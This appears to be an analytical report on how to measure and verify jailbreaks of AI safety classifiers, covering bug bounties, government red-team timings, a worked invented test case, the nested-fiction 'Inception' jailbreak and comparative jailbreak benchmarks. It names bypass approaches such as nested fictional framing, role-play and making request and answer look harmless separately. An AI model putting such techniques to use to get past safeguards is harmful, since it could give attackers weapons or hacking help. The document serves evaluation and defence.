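| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the border |

Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" for the bounty is suitably cautious, since it is close to the bottom of the interval. Sharma and colleagues worked out the hours from usage logs and checked them against participants' own reports, which they warn may make the total too high.

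In the public challenge, nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. On February 9, Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, announced that someone had now done so but that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. His statement accurately described what Anthropic knew at the time, but four days later the company reported that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

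Four participants cleared all eight levels, all on the last two days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of that would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Some delay is unsurprising, because people had to work through the questions and Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day. But the pattern also fits attackers learning as they went, which the rule of three assumes doesn't happen.

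The bounty found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result sets an upper limit of one success per 1,000 hours, or up to about four in the 3,700 hours of the public challenge. Challenge participants found one, or two counting the borderline case, which is within that limit. The bounty result was therefore misleading only to people who took it to mean that no universal jailbreak existed.

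The comparison is rough because the two systems differed. The prototype in the bounty would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat service, so the company could not have sold it in that form. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The public challenge presumably used something closer to the later version, in which case its classifiers refused fewer honest users but were also easier for attackers to get past.

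The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. A real attacker may therefore take longer to find a universal jailbreak than the challenge's rate of one in 3,700 hours suggests.

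### What the count of zero leaves out

One report in the private bounty at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in Anthropic's test setup that let through up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, so they didn't count it. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have got the forbidden text. A customer who wants to know whether the whole product is safe should count such failures.

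The count also leaves out partial successes. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in February 2025 that Anthropic's goal disappointed him because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Of the 113 reports in the private bounty, nine described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

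Sharma and colleagues have good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because a beginner trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. At that rate, someone who needed ten such answers would get them all about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10), if the steps were independent and equally hard.

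This reasoning is weaker for hacking, where a single working exploit may be enough to do damage. The Fable 5 bounty produced two jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, each of which worked on one task. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per 1,000 hours, or about one every 160 hours. Both jailbreaks were on simpler tasks that defenders also perform, so they may not have been serious. But Anthropic reported the zero in its announcement and mentioned these two jailbreaks only in the system card.

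### What the successor system changed

The first Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. Attackers exploited this by making each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. They then reduced the computation needed by using the two-stage arrangement that Fable 5 later used, in which the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the first system. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests.

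Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each stage of the design. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
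| One classifier reads request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then a classifier (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust of the four, but the absence of universal jailbreaks in its testing is weak evidence of that. If it were as easy to break as the first-generation design, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and would produce none about 32% of the time. The final version also had the fewest attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours.

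The version with two classifiers in sequence had a much more impressive record, with no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. At the first-generation rate, the chance of that result would be only about 4%. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty correctly showed that the system was harder for its participants to break, but it did not test the system against the experts' skills and tools.

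The Fable 5 results follow the same pattern, and the specialists' result is better evidence than the bounty's of how the guardrail would hold up against well-resourced attackers.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI instead reports how long its experts needed to succeed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The first took about 10 minutes of expert effort to jailbreak and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

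The 40-fold increase in time is real progress, but part of it comes from a difference in the work required. For the first model, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while for the second, the expert had to invent a new universal jailbreak. AISI also chose biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and found much less progress elsewhere, similar to the gap between subjects that Xander Davies described.

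Results from 2026 do not suggest that the times are still growing at that pace. The Decoder reports that AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security company, writes that OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, describes universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of AISI's pre-launch testing, some developed within hours. OpenAI said it had blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

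These times come from different subjects and tasks, so six hours for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker after the seven-hour result. Davies says the times might also level off because his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve. A constant time could then mean that both sides are improving at the same rate.

A developer's clean record also depends on whether it lets such a team test its models. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Finding no universal jailbreak before launch is much less surprising if the developer leaves out the testers who have broken every system they tried.

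### Whether hours are a sound measure

The number of hours it takes to break a guardrail is more informative than just whether it was broken, particularly when the same team attacks two systems with the same goal. Comparing hours between different teams can be very misleading.

One reason is that developers tend to report everyone's hours added together, while a successful attacker reports only their own. In the tests of the first-generation design, the four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks needed 27 hours on average, by their own account. All the participants together made 695,000 attempts. At 100 attempts an hour, that would be about 7,000 hours, or 1,750 for each universal jailbreak. The two methods give 27 and 1,750 hours for the same guardrail, so AISI's seven hours and Anthropic's 1,000 can't be compared without adjusting for this difference.

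The hours reported for an attack usually count from when the team gets access to the model, so they leave out earlier practice and any software the team had already written. An automated attack makes them even harder to interpret, because a person may spend 20 minutes starting a program that then runs all weekend. A useful report would give the person's time, the computing cost and the number of attempts separately.

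Most importantly, the hours measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, not to copy one. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores the time needed for copying separately.

### Attackers with different patience

If estimates of the hours needed to break a model are at least roughly right, a longer time protects against some attackers far more than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that an expert attacker has a constant chance of success per unit of time and takes an average of 10 minutes to break one model and seven hours to break another. The chance of success within a time *t* is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average time to success.

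| Time before giving up | Average of 10 minutes | Average of 7 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% |
| 40 hours | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

The stronger guardrail stops nearly all the attackers who give up after 10 minutes and most of those who give up after an hour. It makes almost no difference to someone prepared to spend a working week. The guardrail might stop beginners for weeks. A criminal group that expects to earn a large sum from an attack can easily spend 40 hours on it and can hire someone with the skills.

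An attacker unwilling to spend long finding a jailbreak can also use one that a more patient attacker has published. The protection in the right-hand column then lasts only until someone publishes a universal jailbreak for the developer's system, unless the developer blocks it quickly. AISI argues that delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

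Seven hours of attacks also give the developer a chance to notice them. At the pace of Anthropic's bounty, an attacker would make about 700 attempts in that time, and the classifiers would presumably block and record many of them.

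## How to test a reported jailbreak

In this invented example, a company launches a model called Alder, which has a classifier for hacking requests and sends whatever the classifier blocks to a weaker model, Birch. At launch, the company promises that Alder won't write a working exploit even for a skilled attacker who spends a week trying. Two days later, someone posts three screenshots and declares Alder broken. The screenshots show an exploit for a flaw in a photo-sharing program, code that scrambles a victim's files, and a scam email.

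A small team could use a few hundred model runs and some expert help to find out how strong the screenshots are as evidence. It should do the cheapest checks first so that it doesn't pay experts to grade an answer from the wrong model.

### 1. Write down what the guardrail was supposed to stop

Testers should record the developer's claim, the date, the product and the model version before they study the screenshots. Otherwise, a critic can count any unpleasant output as a failure, and the developer can decide afterwards that it never meant to block that output. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, testers could start from the list of blocked and permitted uses that Anthropic published in July. They would need a dated copy, because Anthropic says the classifiers' behaviour may change.

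Developers' claims are often too vague to test. Testers then have to choose an interpretation that a result could contradict, and publish it with their findings. For Alder, they write "no working exploit within 40 hours of skilled work".

The scam email falls outside this claim. It may show a real problem with Alder, but it isn't evidence about the guardrail against exploits.

### 2. Get the full records and confirm which model answered

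A screenshot of a jailbreak usually shows one question and one answer, but the attacker may have controlled much more of what the model read. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, divides the input into five parts that an attacker can manipulate: the system prompt, the earlier messages, the main request, the model's tools and any follow-up messages. In a jailbreak, the earlier messages are typically fabricated. Someone who copies only the visible question may therefore fail to reproduce a genuine jailbreak.

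Alder's records show that Birch wrote the file-scrambling code after Alder's classifier blocked the request. The code may be a reason to examine Birch, but Alder's classifier worked. Alder did write the exploit, so the testers continue with the exploit. The records also show that 30 attempts failed over six hours before one succeeded, which nobody could have known from the screenshot.

If the reporter won't share the prompts, or the developer won't confirm which model answered, the testers should call the report unverified rather than false.

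### 3. Repeat the attempt and count the failures

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an exploit in one conversation and a refusal in the next. Testers should decide on the number of runs in advance, because a team that keeps trying until one works can report a success even if the jailbreak rarely works. They should also start each run in a fresh conversation and count every block and refusal.

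They run the Alder prompt 40 times. Alder returns code in 22 runs, and the classifier blocks the other 18.

Repeating the test also protects the reporter from a hasty denial. If a jailbreak works a third of the time, a developer who tries it three times has about a 30% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then announce in good faith that it isn't real.

Studies of how often a technique works in general need far more runs. According to Knowledge at Wharton, researchers held 126,000 conversations with three models to test whether ordinary persuasion makes models comply with objectionable requests.

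### 4. Send the same request without the jailbreak, and to weaker models

Sending the same request without the jailbreak's special wording shows whether that wording made a difference. Here the classifier blocked the plain request in all 40 runs, so the special wording did get past it. If Alder had written the exploit for anyone who asked, there would have been nothing to bypass. That would have meant either that the company allowed such requests or that its guardrail had a much larger gap than the screenshots suggested.

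To learn whether the attacker gained anything from the jailbreak, the testers give the same task to a weaker model that is free to download and has no guardrails. It returns code in 35 of 40 runs. Both models have to get the same number of tries and the same hints, because a tester who gives the weaker model extra help until it succeeds will underestimate what the jailbreak added.

### 5. Have experts grade whole answers without knowing their source

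The testers now have 57 pieces of code, 22 from Alder and 35 from the free model. They shuffle the pieces, remove anything that identifies the model, and give them to experts, who run each one on an isolated machine. The experts find that 14 of Alder's 22 pieces work, compared with 13 of the free model's 35.

The free model and the jailbroken Alder produced working exploits about equally often, although the free model had looked much more helpful to an attacker before the grading. Their success rates, 35% and 32.5%, differ by a single exploit. With only 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Alder's rate is about 22% to 50%.

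Hiding the source of an answer matters most when the experts have to use judgement. An expert who knows that the answer came from a famous model may assume that a confusing passage is clever, while an employee of the developer may see a mistake. If the answer is code, running it leaves less room for bias, but testing a procedure for making a chemical weapon by following it would be too dangerous.

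The number of useless answers is also worth recording. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out, because the attacker then supplies the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. In the Alder case, an attacker could pick out the working exploits just by running them.

### 6. Try related tasks

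So far the testers know about one exploit for one well-known flaw. They choose 20 more exploit-writing tasks and try the method ten times on each. The free model can do ten of these tasks. The other ten are harder, and Alder can do them only with its safeguards off, so the company has to help select them. Unless the company confirms that Alder can do the hard tasks, a failure on one might only mean that Alder lacked the skill.

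The method produces a working exploit for four of the ten easier tasks and for none of the harder ones. On this evidence, it doesn't unlock the abilities that make Alder more dangerous than a free model. Without this step, a single exploit could lead critics to assume that Alder would write any exploit or, if it was harmless, lead the company to assume that the method was harmless too.

Even if the method fails on all ten hard tasks, testers can't rule out that it works on up to about a quarter of such tasks. If it worked on 26% of them, testers would still have about a 5% chance of picking ten on which it fails (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Adding more tasks would narrow that range faster than adding more tries at the same ten.

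### 7. Only then compare the result with what people believed

The company claimed Alder would withstand a week of skilled work, but the reporter got a working exploit in six hours. The guardrail therefore failed, though the failure was narrow and gave the attacker no measurable gain.

To find out whether people were too confident in Alder, the testers need evidence of what people believed and did. Suppose a survey from the week of the launch asked 200 customers how long Alder would resist jailbreaks, and 140 said that nobody could get an exploit from it within a week. Those 140 were too confident, and 30 of them had already postponed security updates as a result.

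Testers who start with the company's advertising can easily mistake an exaggerated slogan for a technical failure. A guardrail failure also doesn't by itself show that customers were misled, since they may have expected the guardrail to fail.

Changing a single result can change either half of the verdict.

| Changed result | Did the guardrail fail? | Was confidence in it too high? |
| --- | --- | --- |
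| None | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Birch wrote the exploit too | Not shown | Not shown |
| None of Alder's code works | Not shown, because the claim was about working exploits | Not shown |
| The method also works on nine of the ten harder tasks | Yes, broadly, and attackers gain a lot | Yes, with more at stake |
| The company had promised only to stop casual misuse | No | Yes |
| Most customers had expected a skilled attacker to succeed within a day | Yes, narrowly | No |

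In the last two rows, Alder gives the same answers as in the original case. Only the company's promise or the customers' expectations differ.

### Testing the fix

The company now retrains its classifier and announces that the posted prompt no longer works. That proves little, because adding the exact wording to a list of banned phrases would have had the same result. Timm and colleagues expected developers to patch widely shared prompts, so they usually adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them. They expected the underlying mechanism to still work when reworded.

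A stronger test uses rewordings of the prompt that the developer has never seen. Before the developer changes anything, the testers write 60 rewordings that work on the current version. They give the developer 30 and keep the other 30 for the test.

| Prompts tried after the fix | Blocked |
| --- | --- |
| The original prompt, in 40 fresh runs | 40 of 40 |
| Variants the company had | 29 of 30 |
| Variants the testers kept | 12 of 30 |

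The company could truthfully say that its classifier blocked the reported prompt every time, even though 60% of the hidden variants still work. The classifier has mostly learned to recognise particular wordings. Blocking 28 of the 30 hidden variants would have been good evidence that it recognises the method. The testers can't reuse the hidden variants many times, because the company learns something about them whenever it hears the results and adjusts the classifier.

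Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it didn't say whether anyone outside the company had held back some of those cases. In the same announcement, it promised to share with the US government the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. The government can then test them independently.

Testers also have to send the same harmless requests to the old and new versions to check whether the fix blocks more of them. If the old classifier wrongly blocks 100 of 10,000 ordinary programming requests and the new one blocks 250, the company has to decide whether the extra protection justifies 150 more mistaken blocks. The sample has to be large because the increase can be small. The rise of 0.38 percentage points for the first Constitutional Classifiers, about four requests in 1,000, could be hard to distinguish from chance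 in a small sample.

The right sample of harmless requests depends on the jailbreak. If the method used an elaborate cipher, the classifier could block everything in that cipher and few honest users would notice. The Amazon researchers had asked Fable 5 to "fix this code", which programmers ask all the time, so a sample for testing the updated classifier should contain plenty of such requests.

A fix for one subject can also leave others unprotected. When Timm and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's Grok, they found ten expert-built jailbreaks that worked across biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas they tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many such jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. Testers should therefore rerun the whole set of attacks after a fix and whenever the developer replaces the model.

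### Who can run these tests

Developers are in the best position to do most of this testing. They have the traffic records, can switch the safeguards off for comparison, and don't risk losing their accounts. But they also have a stake in the result. In June, the verdict on the Amazon report affected whether Anthropic could sell its best model.

People who report a jailbreak know their method better than anyone else, but they have an incentive to present it dramatically. "I broke Alder" attracts more attention than "I got one old exploit in 35% of runs, about the same rate as with a free model". They also choose which outputs to publish, so others see the failed attempts only if they share them.

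CNAS lists two government bodies among the testers of recent models, alongside developers' own teams and bug bounties: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These government bodies can be more neutral, and their access is improving. In June, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with help from its technical staff and computing power for the tests. But these commitments don't guarantee that the public will see the results, and the public still knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. Testers who rely on a developer's staff and computers may also find it harder to publish unwelcome findings.

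A developer can instead ask an outside expert, as Anthropic did with Katie Moussouris. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, and called Fable 5's behaviour just "the model working as intended" for cyber defence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris wasn't paid, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chose the reviewer. A company could show a report to five experts and publicise only the one who agreed with the company. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and Moussouris had relevant expertise. But reading a report is a much weaker check than repeating the experiment, because the reader can't discover anything the experimenters didn't record.

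Since none of these groups has both the access and the independence, it is probably best to divide the work. The reporter would supply the prompts, and the developer would supply the records and an unguarded copy of the model. An outside body would choose the related tasks and keep the hidden variants, and the experts would grade answers without knowing who wrote them. Everyone would agree beforehand that the outside body will publish the counts, whatever the result. It can leave out the prompts and answers so that attackers learn very little.

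### The HackerOne programme and the complaint about "Inception"

When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Anthropic reviews them.

Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock and would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. For less severe jailbreaks, its announcements don't set a deadline for a reply or commit the company to publishing its verdicts.

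A programme like this gets the full prompts to the developer without giving them to attackers, and it leaves a dated record of who knew what. But Anthropic still judges reports about its own guardrails, and a researcher who disagrees with the outcome may have little choice but to go public.

*Anthropic* (2026), an article published on December 5 by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, describes a researcher's earlier work with people from SEI CERT, a security team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In July the researcher described seven jailbreaks that had got language models to provide recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

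According to the article, the researcher retried one of the two jailbreaks, called Inception, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, and exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher also says Anthropic didn't answer emails about it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly, so for now the complaint rests on the researcher's word, as reported by a news site.

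Inception is well documented. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a security notice from April 2025, credits David Kuzsmar, who may not be the person behind the new complaint, with reporting it. To use the method, an attacker asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then builds another inside it. Almost the same wording worked on eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The notice rates the jailbreak low in severity on its own but warns that a motivated attacker could use it for many purposes, such as phishing and malware.

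The notice also states that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but this isn't good evidence that Anthropic was one of them. The CERT Coordination Center had notified Anthropic on March 6, 2025, but recorded no statement from the company and listed its status as unknown. The notice reproduces only one company statement, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that the model had made up the "system prompt" in the example but accepted that the method was an ordinary jailbreak. The jailbreak had evidently bypassed the model's restrictions, even though it didn't expose a real system prompt.

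Someone with the original prompts could easily test the new complaint by running each prompt 40 times on a named version of Claude, with and without the fictional framing, and publishing how many times each one worked. If identical prompts still work, the fix has failed the easiest test, and there is no need to try hidden variants. The researcher similarly argues in the article that even the most basic blacklist would have caught the identical prompts.

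The seriousness of the failure would still be unclear. Recipes for petrol bombs are easy to find, so getting one from the model might not help anyone do more than they already could, and advice on uranium enrichment could range from a textbook summary to something alarming. None of the three published examples is about hacking, so they would all fall outside the HackerOne programme for Fable 5.

"Resolved" may also have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report. But anyone told that a security report was resolved would naturally assume that the method no longer worked. If it still works, the label gave a false sense of security, even if the jailbreak was never very dangerous. The unanswered emails may show that Anthropic handles reports badly, but they aren't evidence about whether Claude is vulnerable.

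### Two shared standards

Testing one report at a time makes it hard to compare developers, because each test has its own tasks, graders and definition of success. In the second half of 2026, two groups published tests that ran the same attacks against several models.

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, published in October, compares models' answers to plain requests with their answers to jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues started with 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 subjects such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They sent the prompts to eight openly downloadable models, first unchanged and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of safe answers to the plain prompts minus the share for the disguised ones. A model that goes from 95% safe answers to 80% has a gap of 15 percentage points.

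Across all the models and attacks, the average gap was 7.57 points. The three smallest models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the five larger models, including the only three that looked safer under attack, had an average gap of about zero. Maple and colleagues call this difference between small and large models preliminary because they tested so few models.

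Unsafe answers increased most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. The most effective attacks included role-play, prompt templates, and methods that put the request inside a special format.

Comparing each model with itself also limits the error that an unreliable judge can introduce. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on plain and disguised prompts, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's recall and its false alarm rate. Such a judge can make the gap look smaller than it is, but can't create one where none exists. A judge can create a false gap only if it treats the two kinds of answer differently, for instance by flagging answers just for their odd format.

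A model can also get a good safety score without understanding what is harmful. If its developer trained it to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, it will also refuse harmless questions that look like one, and it may even score better when attacked than when not. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety scores together with ability scores, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Testers could check for this directly by applying the same jailbreak techniques to harmless questions and counting the refusals.

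The benchmark covers only single-message attacks. MLCommons keeps the exact set of attacks secret so that developers can't train their models to pass and attackers can't copy the prompts. Outsiders therefore can't simply rerun the test, but MLCommons keeps the evidence for approved auditors and researchers to examine.

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in August, tests the commercial models that most people use, focusing on hacking and weapons that can cause mass casualties. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

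| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

This is strong evidence that some companies' guardrails are much weaker than others'. More than three quarters of the expert combinations worked broadly on Grok 4.5, even though the experts hadn't tailored them to any particular model. The experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already revealed, so even an automated search that uses few resources gives a developer a good idea of where its model needs work.

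Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations doesn't rule them out. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the 1,000 were a fair sample of the 100 million possible combinations, there could be up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The experts also failed to find one, which is some evidence that the real number is lower.

Timm and colleagues also propose a minimal standard, which a model meets if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds they list can reliably get it to give practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. They argue that a model that fails lacks readily available protection, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop such attacks. They don't think that passing shows a model is secure.

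When a developer has never stated what its guardrail should withstand, testers can judge it against what other companies' guardrails achieve. Grok 4.5 fell short of that standard, but the result doesn't show that its developer broke its word or that anyone had a false sense of security about Grok. To show a false sense of security, a critic would still need evidence that people had expected better.

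Passing the test is also much easier than withstanding a determined attacker, because Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts to the model's replies. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK AI Security Institute broke that model in six hours. OpenAI's later update to the safeguards may explain part of the difference, but the institute's testers could also revise their attack after each failure.
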